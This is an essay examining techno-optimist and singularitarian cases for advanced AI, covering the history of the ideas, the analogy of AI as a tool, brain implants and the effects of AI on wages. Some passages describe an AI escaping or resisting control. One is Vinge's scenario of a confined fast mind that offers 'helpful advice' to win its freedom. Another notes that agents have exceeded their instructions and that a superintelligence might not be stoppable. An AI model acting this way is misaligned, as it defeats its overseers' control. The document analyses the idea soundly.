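# Techno-optimist and singularitarian arguments for building advanced thinking machines

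## What techno-optimists and singularitarians claim

Techno-optimists believe that technology has been and will remain the main source of human betterment, so people should promote its advance. Singularitarians hold the narrower view that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, and they work towards it. Both groups want more capable artificial intelligence (AI) soon, so they are usually on the same side in public debate. But many techno-optimists think of a very capable machine as a product that people would own and use, while singularitarians mostly expect a mind that surpasses its makers.

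### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Singularity, which gives singularitarians their name, is a point at which machine or enhanced intelligence changes the world so fast that past experience is no longer a guide. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about the future of AI, cites a review that found nine overlapping theories of the Singularity. The most important disagreement is whether the Singularity requires superhuman minds or could consist of very fast technical and economic change without them.

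Safety critics also use the terms "alignment" and "existential risk". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Safety critics argue that AI systems should not become too capable for people to align and control. Some want slower progress, and others want a halt.

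Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", according to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young advocate of superintelligence and later one of its best-known critics, wanted the word for a movement. By his account, preserved in an older draft of the entry on the Alignment Forum, Plus "didn't do much with it" and let him have it.

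Yudkowsky then changed the meaning of "singularitarian". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes an earlier definition, presumably Plus's, under which a singularitarian advocates the idea that technological progress will bring about a singularity. Yudkowsky instead used the word for someone who works towards the Singularity. His definition excludes people who merely think the Singularity is probable and people who want it only for themselves. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, adopted the label in 2005 for his own vision of technology improving the world, in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". According to LessWrong, others apply the word to anyone who predicts a Singularity. Yudkowsky's sense is the most useful of these, since the loose one would include many people who dread the event.

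### How the ideas developed

The belief that progress speeds up is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini find it in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later writers have often extrapolated in the same way from a different trend, usually the one in computer hardware.

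Singularitarians get the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann said that accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that von Neumann had not mentioned, an intelligence explosion in which a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the first such machine the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Admirers of the phrase tend to leave out this condition.

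Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, joined the two ideas. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece, quoted in the entry *Singularity* in a historical dictionary of science fiction, compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole, because nobody outside can see into it. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the idea its standard form. It named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

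Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. He professed a "rampant technological optimism", but he also feared superhuman intelligence, and in the same paper he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

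His readers included the Extropians, a strongly libertarian group of transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity on the Extropians' email list, with Vinge and Yudkowsky taking part. One question was whether humans could understand their successors at all. Yudkowsky says his movement grew out of the ideas of transhumanism and Extropianism, and he credits them with its individualism and distrust of authority.

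The movement soon had an organisation, the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A note in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* dates its creation to July 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) considered whether a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world, and what design would make it benevolent. Within two years of writing the singularitarians' principles, he was therefore working on an early form of the alignment problem, which later became the main subject of the movement's critics.

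Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and published a sequel in 2024. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technological advance speeds the next. He expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s and describes it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Fisher and Severini write that the singularitarian movement later fell out of fashion, but that people still hold its assumptions. They give the example of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that technological progress follows an exponential curve and is "unstoppable".

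Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its adherents treat faster technological growth, above all in AI, as a moral aim. In 2023 they gained a powerful ally in Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the software company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z.

Andreessen published his first essay on the subject, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), on 6 June 2023. He explains what AI is and what it could improve, accuses the people who call for regulation of moral panic or self-interest, and then answers five fears. He rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and proposes countering it with existing criminal law and with AI used for defence. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software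 will 'eat the world'*, counted nearly 7,000 words in the essay. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that Andreessen told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

In his essay on the a16z site, Andreessen uses "AI alignment" to mean the agenda of people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, which he treats as a new form of censorship. Some researchers use the term for a different problem, how to control a machine's aims, and his criticism of censorship doesn't address it.

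Andreessen (2023) published the second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on 16 October 2023. It is written as a creed, and many of its paragraphs open with "We believe". According to the Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, it has 5,200 words and about 108 statements in 15 parts, which run from "Lies" and "Truth" through technology, markets, intelligence and energy to "The Enemy" and a closing list of "Patron Saints". That list begins with two pseudonymous e/acc accounts and includes Kurzweil. Andreessen puts "existential risk" among the enemies, as one of the names under which he claims a campaign of demoralisation has run for six decades. He offers the list of saints in place of notes and citations, so readers have to go back to the June essay for most of his reasons about AI. His firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a podcast about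 it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

### Where the two positions part

A techno-optimist need not believe in the Singularity, only that AI will do for this century roughly what electricity did for the last one, and that the gains will again outweigh the harms. Some of Andreessen's writing fits this modest version. In June he called AI a computer program like any other. In his October manifesto he wrote that "we are not Utopians" and that "change only happens on the margin", but he also promised an "intelligence takeoff" and asked readers to help fulfil Kurzweil's law. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, understandably did not believe the disclaimer. Andreessen seems to hold both the modest view and the dramatic one, and he moves between them without saying so.

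Expecting a Singularity does not make someone an optimist. The futurist David Wood explains in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that he has "singularitarian" printed on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he warns that the change is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people pay it no attention. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil, relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century, and devoted the book to the danger.

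Fisher and Severini therefore sort people first by whether they expect AGI to transform society, and only then by whether they welcome it. They class both Kurzweil and the scientists who signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023 as "transformationalists". The other group, the sceptics, doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, a news report on the manifesto, makes much the same division. In its account, advocates of a pause and opponents of limits both think AI will decide civilisation's fate, while a separate camp of critics, many of them academics, calls both views hype and points to bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The sorting helps separate the dispute over whether AI will transform society from the dispute over whether that would be good. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly counts against the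 sceptics but does not settle the disagreement between optimists and safety critics.

### The case as a chain of claims

The full case, drawn from the works above, consists of eight claims. No single author makes all eight, and the two camps rely on them to different degrees.

1. Machines are tools. Andreessen relies on this more than anyone: people build AI, own it and control it. Vinge denied it of superhuman machines, which he thought would be our tools no more than we are the tools of rabbits.
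2. These tools augment people, which means that they make people more capable, as opposed to doing the work in their place. Andreessen promises a tutor for every child and a collaborator for every scientist. Singularitarians accept augmentation too, but often as a road to something beyond the human. Close links between people and computers were one of Vinge's four routes.
3. Progress accelerates. Kurzweil's forecast stands or falls with this claim. An ordinary techno-optimist needs only that progress continue.
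4. Machines will improve machines. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the most distinctive claim on the singularitarian side. Andreessen's "upward spiral" of intelligence has more in it: more clever people at work, people in partnership with machines, and better AI.
5. The gains are vast. Both camps say so, on different scales. Andreessen writes of falling prices, rising wages and a population of 50 billion or more. Yudkowsky, in 2000, hoped for an end to pain, poverty and old age.
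6. Delay is costly. Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Yudkowsky made a similar point 23 years earlier and more personally: his four grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way.
7. The machines will be safe enough. Andreessen's ground is that AI is not alive and has no goals, any more than a toaster has. The early Yudkowsky allowed that superintelligences might break humanity up "into spare atoms", and he put his hope in careful design. Vinge doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would hold.
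8. Slowing down is worse than going on. In the June essay, as a16z published it, Andreessen argues that stopping AI would take totalitarian policing, and that the greatest risk is Chinese dominance. Yudkowsky expected bans to drive the work to rogue states and terrorists. Vinge thought competition too strong for any ban to hold, which is a reason to expect slowing down to fail and no reason to welcome what comes next.

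Some of these claims can be false without making the rest false. AI may still cure diseases and raise wages even if progress never accelerates and machines never redesign themselves, so a modest techno-optimism doesn't depend on those two predictions. A singularitarian can also reject the claim that machines are tools, as Vinge did.

Andreessen argues that AI is safe because it is a tool with no aims of its own. But the most extravagant promises depend on machines that design their own successors, and Vinge argued that such machines would no longer be tools. An optimist who accepts both Andreessen's argument and these promises has to explain how a system could redesign itself many times and still have no aims of its own, or else find another reason to think it safe, as Yudkowsky tried to do in 2001.

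The last claim in the chain also depends on the claim about safety. Delay may cause deaths, as Andreessen and the early Yudkowsky both held. Whether it causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how likely the machines are to do catastrophic harm, and on whether the extra time would make that harm less likely.

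## Thinking machines as the next human tool

A modest techno-optimist rests nearly everything on the claim that machines are tools. Andreessen never sets the argument out formally, and neither did the computing pioneers who made the case before him, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People have always extended their powers with tools, and on the whole they have gained from doing so.
2. Writing, arithmetic notation and computers extended the mind much as hammers and levers extended the body.
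3. AI is one more tool of this kind.
4. People should therefore expect AI to serve them and to enlarge what they can do.

This is an argument from analogy, so it works only if AI shares the features that made earlier tools serve their users.

Andreessen states the argument most plainly when he writes that "Technology is a tool", in a June essay extracted in *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He adds that fire can cook food or burn people, and that rocks can be used to build houses or bludgeon people. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls human intelligence the lever behind science, medicine, art and much else. He credits it with raising the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and he expects a machine that augments intelligence to improve everything that intelligence has improved so far. He writes that AI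 is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology".

But a tool serves whoever holds it, so the argument can show at most that AI will enlarge the powers of its users. Whether everyone else gains depends on who those users are and what they want. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who wrote critical notes in the margins of Andreessen's essay, complains that its list of things intelligence has given us leaves out weapons. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the premise about tools, because someone can take weapons into account and still judge that tool-making has done more good than harm.

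### Tools for thinking

The claim about the mind has better support than Andreessen gives it, most of it about sixty years old. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, describes recording his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he understood at a glance once they were drawn, and several more converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, after which he needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they required. If that is common, a machine that does the clerical work changes which questions people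 take on, as well as how fast they answer them.

Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work between decisions. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, each of which depends on the other to survive. He distinguished this from a "mechanically extended man", in which the person supplies all the direction and the machine only extends the person's arm or eye. So one of the founding texts of the tool argument describes mutual dependence, which is rather different from using a tool.

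Licklider also did not think the partnership would last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he valued the interim because he expected it to be the most creative period in human history. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider used that guess to allow five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

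Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, developed the idea into a fuller theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He aimed to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He thought that intelligence seldom limited people's effectiveness. They worked within a system that nobody had designed as a whole, which he called H-LAM/T, short for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artefacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language covers the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person follows, and training enables the person to use all three.

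Engelbart argued that a change in one part of this system spreads to the others. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could copy passages out of old drafts, which is roughly a word processor. Someone who could rearrange text so easily would write down ideas in any order, sort them later, and take on arguments too complex to handle with a typewriter.

His group also ran the experiment in reverse, by fastening a pencil to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. Engelbart asked what would have happened if people had evolved in a world where the neatest available pen handled like a brick. He thought record-keeping would have taken a different form, which would have changed commerce and government, and that the effort of writing would have discouraged long calculations and careful written reasoning. The demonstration is not very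 rigorous, but it makes it easy to believe that thought depends on tools.

Engelbart described the computer as the latest step in how humans work with concepts. People first handled concepts directly, then learned to represent them with symbols, so that a shepherd with twenty-seven sheep no longer had to remember what each one looked like. Later they manipulated the symbols outside their heads, with a stick in sand or a pencil on paper. A computer would manipulate them automatically. He gave the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which works out, for instance, that one window will reflect the sun strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart called this process "intelligence amplification", a term he traced to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He meant that the person and the tools together have the amplified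 intelligence, not that the person becomes cleverer. In this sense, he wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

If Engelbart was right, AI continues something very old, but part of his theory makes modern AI look less familiar. In his example, writing a memo takes planning, composing, copying and distributing, as well as an "executive capability" that decides which of these to use and when. Only the architect has this capability, not the clerk.

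### Tools as parts of the mind

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) later argued, in *The extended mind*, that some tools become part of the mind that uses them. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can turn a shape 90 degrees by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to select the button, or by imagining the turn, which takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so Clark and Chalmers count the pressing as part of the player's thinking. On their principle, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when it happens outside.

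They then extend the principle from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she consulted her memory. Four features of the case support this:

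- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They consider it debatable whether belief requires the last of these. Brie Gertler, a philosopher who criticises the argument, regards none of this as settled and considers the claim about beliefs more contentious than the claim about processing.

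The tool argument doesn't depend on Clark and Chalmers's claim about beliefs, but techno-optimists would have good reason to welcome that claim, because few people fear their own memory. An AI assistant could meet three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions if its user consulted it about everything, could always reach it and accepted its answers automatically. It would usually fail the condition about past endorsement, because a new answer is one the user has never considered.

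Automatic acceptance also makes the arrangement risky. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has written down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes the wrong address and walks to it. Otto writes his own entries, but the user of an AI assistant relies on entries that a company's system composes and that the company can change. The user also checks the assistant less as it becomes more fully part of the user's mind in this sense.

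Clark and Chalmers also allow that some of a person's beliefs could reside in someone else, such as a spouse, an accountant or a waiter who remembers the person's favourite dishes. But an accountant has his own purposes and could steal from his client, so something can extend a person's mind without being that person's tool.

### Who controls the tool

Earlier tools served people largely because people stayed in control of them. The table below breaks control into four questions and applies them to a hammer, a calculator, an AI agent of 2026 and a hypothetical superintelligence. An AI agent is a system that uses software to pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for an instruction at each one.

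| | Hammer | Calculator | AI agent, 2026 | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user | The user | The user sets the main goal; the agent sets many of the smaller ones on the way | Its makers, if alignment succeeds; otherwise perhaps the system itself |
| Who chooses the means? | The user, blow by blow | The designer, who fixed the procedure in advance | Mostly the agent, within the permissions it has | The system |
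| Who can check the result? | Anyone who looks at the nail | Anyone with pencil, paper and patience | The user on short tasks; on long ones, often only an expert or an automated test | Possibly nobody without help from other machines |
| Who can stop it? | The user, by putting it down | The user, by switching it off | The user or operator, if they notice in time | Uncertain |

A calculator's user already gives up the choice of method, which does no harm because the procedure never varies and the answer is easy to check. Agents differ from calculators because they work out their own procedures for stated goals, as Licklider predicted in 1960 that computers would "in due course". He observed that instructions to computers specified the steps to take, whereas instructions to people specified goals. Nobody sets out from Boston for Los Angeles, for example, with every turn of the route written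 down. Instructing an agent is therefore more like briefing an employee than using a hammer, and agents have sometimes exceeded their instructions. The user has handed over much of what Engelbart called executive capability, which the architect in his example kept.

Andreessen's phrase about ownership and control conflates the two, but a person can own something without controlling it. A racehorse's owner has every legal right over the horse and can still be thrown by it. Ownership determines who profits from an AI system and may also determine who is held responsible for the damage, but it doesn't settle any of the questions in the table.

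An optimist can reply that people often delegate to those with more expertise. Patients can't check a surgeon's reasoning, and shareholders don't choose how a chief executive pursues their goals, yet both arrangements mostly work because people rely on track records, second opinions and the power to dismiss. The same methods should work for AI agents to some extent. They work less well when the system acts much faster than its supervisors can read, or when the second opinion comes from a copy of the same system. They also depend on the supervisor keeping the power to dismiss the system, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

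The analogy therefore weakens from left to right across the table. It gives good grounds for optimism about software whose results people can check and which they can switch off, some grounds for optimism about today's agents, and very little about a superintelligence. Andreessen needs it to hold across the whole table. He promises an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but when he discusses the dangers he describes AI as mathematics and code that wants nothing. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. That is a little harsh, since a program could behave patiently without wanting anything, but Andreessen does promise the benefits of the systems on the right of the table while basing his reassurance about the dangers on those on the left.

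### Vinge's objection

Vinge, himself part of the movement, objected that superhuman machines would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is weaker than it seems because rabbits did not build people, and people have aims of their own that came from evolution, whereas Andreessen argues that AI has no such history. A machine can also surpass its user and still be a tool, as cranes do in strength and calculators do in speed.

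But Vinge also argued that such a machine would be hard to confine. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would eventually think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge considered this an easy case because the prisoner is only a fast human. Speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight, and a machine whose mind was better than ours, not just faster, would be even harder to confine. The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to escape. A machine that did not want to escape would not use its advantage that way, although its masters might have trouble telling whether it wanted to.

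Vinge admired the idea of governing a superintelligence by rules. He described a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, who could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. The tool argument's best hope is a superintelligence like this, which remains a tool because it is built to serve. Vinge doubted that anyone would get one, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competitors would then build the unrestricted one. This objection is more about people than machines, so Andreessen's remark that AI isn't alive doesn't answer it.

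### Amplifying people instead

As an alternative to AI, Vinge proposed improving the user, which he called Intelligence Amplification (IA). He thought this was a much easier way to reach superhuman ability, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, that artists and programs work more closely together, and that decision-support software take guidance from its users instead of handing them answers. He also regarded the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought it might produce the Singularity first.

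Vinge used nearly the same term as Engelbart for a more ambitious aim. Engelbart wanted to help ordinary people cope with harder problems, while Vinge wanted a path to minds beyond the human level, with people taking part in the transition. Intelligence amplification (IA) answers Vinge's own objection only as long as the person contributes something the machine lacks. Once the machine does better alone, the person adds nothing, and the tool argument faces the same objection again. Studies of people working with AI differ by task on how near that point is.

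Vinge had hoped that IA would prove clearly safer, but he ended up unconvinced. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version of his paper, he warns that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He thought that a creature built from nothing might turn out kinder than people, who carry millions of years of evolved rivalry. His view challenges the assumption that power is safe as long as a human holds it.

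### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's reply is more radical. He expects people to merge with machines, adding machine intelligence directly to their own. In his 2024 sequel, he predicts that microscopic robots will connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud sometime in the 2030s. If this happens, Vinge's comparison with rabbits would no longer fit, because the superhuman minds would be us, or would at least have developed from us.

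By Clark and Chalmers's standard, a modest merger has already happened. They thought that information a person can reliably access can be part of that person's mind even if the connection is slow, as with Otto's notebook. But a notebook doesn't let Otto keep up with a superintelligence. Kurzweil's merger requires a link that carries a great deal of information in both directions, so that a person can take part in the machine's thinking as it happens. The link would also have to be safe enough for healthy people to want it, and arrive before machines that can work without human partners.

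In 1993, Vinge thought it feasible to build a link between a brain and a computer that carried 100 bits per second, because the brain could learn to use roughly placed electrodes. Such a link would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from a menu. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a dense web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel beyond those the brain already has looked so much harder that he suggested growing the electrodes into an embryo's brain as it developed, starting with animals.

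Developers have since built the slow kind of link, a brain-computer interface, which picks up signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. The best-known developer is Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which began human trials in the United States in 2024. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* describes the implant as about the size of a US quarter and says its users control computers, phones and assistive devices by thought. On 31 December 2025, Musk announced plans for "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery during 2026.

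The latest count of Neuralink patients is still small. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a less reliable source posted on a shop's blog and online in June 2026, puts it at 26 after roughly two and a half years. One trial enrols people with quadriplegia, and in another, researchers are trying to decode words for people with severe speech impairment. Neuralink also has a project to restore vision, which would mean sending information into the brain. Surgeons at UCLH in London operated on seven British patients between October and December 2025, and the hospital describes its part of the work as a study of safety and function in people with paralysis (UCLH, 2026).

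Patients do seem to find the device useful. Heise's *Twelve people have now been implanted with Musk's Neuralink* reports that, by the company's own count, its then twelve patients had worn the device for a total of 2,000 days and used it for more than 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half hours a day. Heise adds that Neuralink had disclosed little about how the newer patients were faring. Live in the Future, a technology site, complains more specifically that the company has not published detailed data on adverse events for patients 3 to 21.

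Other companies work on a similar scale. The same site reports that Synchron enrolled six patients with severe paralysis in its COMMAND trial. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through the jugular vein to a blood vessel above the motor cortex. Fromson reports that surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted a wireless interface made by Paradromics in a person for the first time. The patient is a woman who has difficulty speaking, and the study mainly examines long-term safety.

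All of these trials aim to restore an ability that patients lost to illness or injury. In Engelbart's terms, the implants take the brick off the pencil for people who have had to write with one. This benefit is real and may be large, but the implants do not yet give anyone extra memory or better reasoning, and they offer little to a healthy person who can use a keyboard. Progress could speed up, and Kurzweil's timetable allows a few more years for it, but nothing in these trials suggests that human brains will soon keep pace with AI.

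Even a very fast link would not settle which part of the merged mind sets the goals. Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook, but he decides whether to go. In a merger where the machine did nearly all the thinking, the human part might have no more say than the operators of the large automated control systems that Licklider saw in 1960. Those operators mainly did what the engineers had failed to automate.

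## Whether AI makes people more capable or replaces them

Andreessen expects AI to benefit workers much more than automation benefited Licklider's operators. In his October manifesto, he argues that markets set wages by workers' marginal productivity, which technology raises, so technology "drives wages up, not down". He adds that comparative advantage, in a properly free market, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". If he is right on both points, wages will rise and employment will stay high however capable AI becomes.

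### Productivity and pay

Marginal productivity is the extra output an employer gets from one more hour of work, and economists generally agree that competition pulls wages towards it. New technology most obviously raises average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse move 10,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots, after which five people move 20,000. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 4,000, but a sixth worker might add nothing, and competition pulls wages towards what that worker would add.

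Andreessen appeals to 300 years of history in which productivity and wages rose together. Wages broadly did rise with productivity, because machines took over some tasks and made the remaining human ones more valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as machines take over more and more tasks. Each newly automated task makes the economy more productive, which tends to raise wages, but it also leaves workers competing for the tasks that remain. Past a certain threshold, labour is no longer scarce, people and machines become interchangeable in the next task to be done, and the cost of the machine determines the wage. Andreessen's 300 years all precede any such threshold, so they can't show what would happen after it.

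### What comparative advantage proves

The principle of comparative advantage comes from the economist David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Take an AI system and a person, Maya, who can both write letters and analyse data:

| | Analyses per hour | Letters per hour | Analyses given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
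| Maya | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to write two letters, it could do ten analyses. Maya can write two letters in an hour, in which she could otherwise do one analysis. If the AI's owner needs two letters and pays Maya anything worth between one and ten analyses to write them, both she and the owner are better off. Maya can earn up to ten times what she could produce by analysing data herself, and Andreessen is right that many people overlook this gain.

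The principle doesn't say what ten analyses are worth. Suppose anyone can copy the AI system and rent a copy for $1 an hour. Twenty letters then cost $1, so nobody will pay Maya more than ten cents for the two she writes in an hour. Her comparative advantage is exactly what it was, and trade still benefits both sides, but she can't live on the proceeds. In general, if a machine costs *r* an hour to rent and produces *m* units of something in that time, a person who produces *h* units can earn at most

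*r* × *h*/*m*

an hour from that work. She will choose the task in which *h*/*m* is highest. There is no such ceiling on a task that machines can't do at all, and this has protected workers through earlier waves of automation.

Andreessen can answer that prices will fall too. He expects cheap intelligence and energy to make all physical goods "as cheap as pencils", so ten cents might buy a lot. It would still buy Maya ten analyses, but she also needs housing and food, and *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) raises the possibility that these, along with energy, become more expensive relative to wages if AGI and advanced robots make labour reproducible. Whether she can live on her wage would then depend on the price of things that machines can't easily make more of.

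The principle also doesn't guarantee that there will be enough jobs. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. If the going wage falls below subsistence, or below what it costs an employer to deal with a person, the trade won't happen. The essay suggests that people may need some means of support other than pay, and unlike horses, they can own shares and vote themselves an income. Andreessen rejects the best-known proposal of this kind, a universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His optimism therefore depends more than most optimists' on wages staying high enough to live on.

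### Whether scarce computing power would protect wages

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), gives the best defence of Andreessen's conclusion. The defence rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If computing power stays scarce and people find enormously valuable uses for it, an hour of machine time will be expensive however little electricity it takes. If that hour costs $1,000, the ceiling on Maya's wage rises from ten cents to $100. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists. A computer could read thousands of scans in the time it would spend on discussions with patients and clinicians, so it makes sense to leave the discussions to people.

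This is correct, but only while the scarcity lasts. When machine time is worth far more than it costs to supply, companies build more machines, and the rental price falls towards the cost of building and running them. A shortage of advanced chips could stop companies from building more for a while, and so could a law that capped computing power.

A shortage of energy or land would help people less, because they need those too and would have to bid against the machines for them. Korinek and Suh find that when they add a resource in fixed supply to their model, such as raw materials or energy, wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation. In his reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Steve Newman objects more broadly that the principle of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in such unfamiliar conditions.

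Smith claims less than Andreessen. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had argued only that plentiful, well-paid human work was possible, however good AI became. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* describes a much worse outcome that is also compatible with comparative advantage, in which people keep a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of current wages. So Andreessen is wrong to say "guarantees", although his prediction may still be right.

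### Experiments on people working with AI

How much people still contribute is an empirical question. The claim that AI makes people more capable would be wrong for a given job if AI did the work better alone than with a person's help, or if people who relied on AI lost the skills they needed to supervise it. It would also be wrong if employers used AI mainly to cut staff, without paying the remaining workers more.

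Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI generally did better than people without it. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This loss appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content.

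The benefit of combining people with AI also depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the AI 73, and together they reached only 69. People who were less accurate than the AI seem to have been bad at judging when to overrule it.

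Whether AI makes people more capable depends on the comparison. Workers usually do better with AI than without it. An employer may instead want to know whether a worker using AI does better than the AI alone, and in the hotel experiment the AI did better alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them tested systems much weaker than today's. Better systems will outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a person will then make the results worse more often, unless people also get better at deciding when to defer to the AI.

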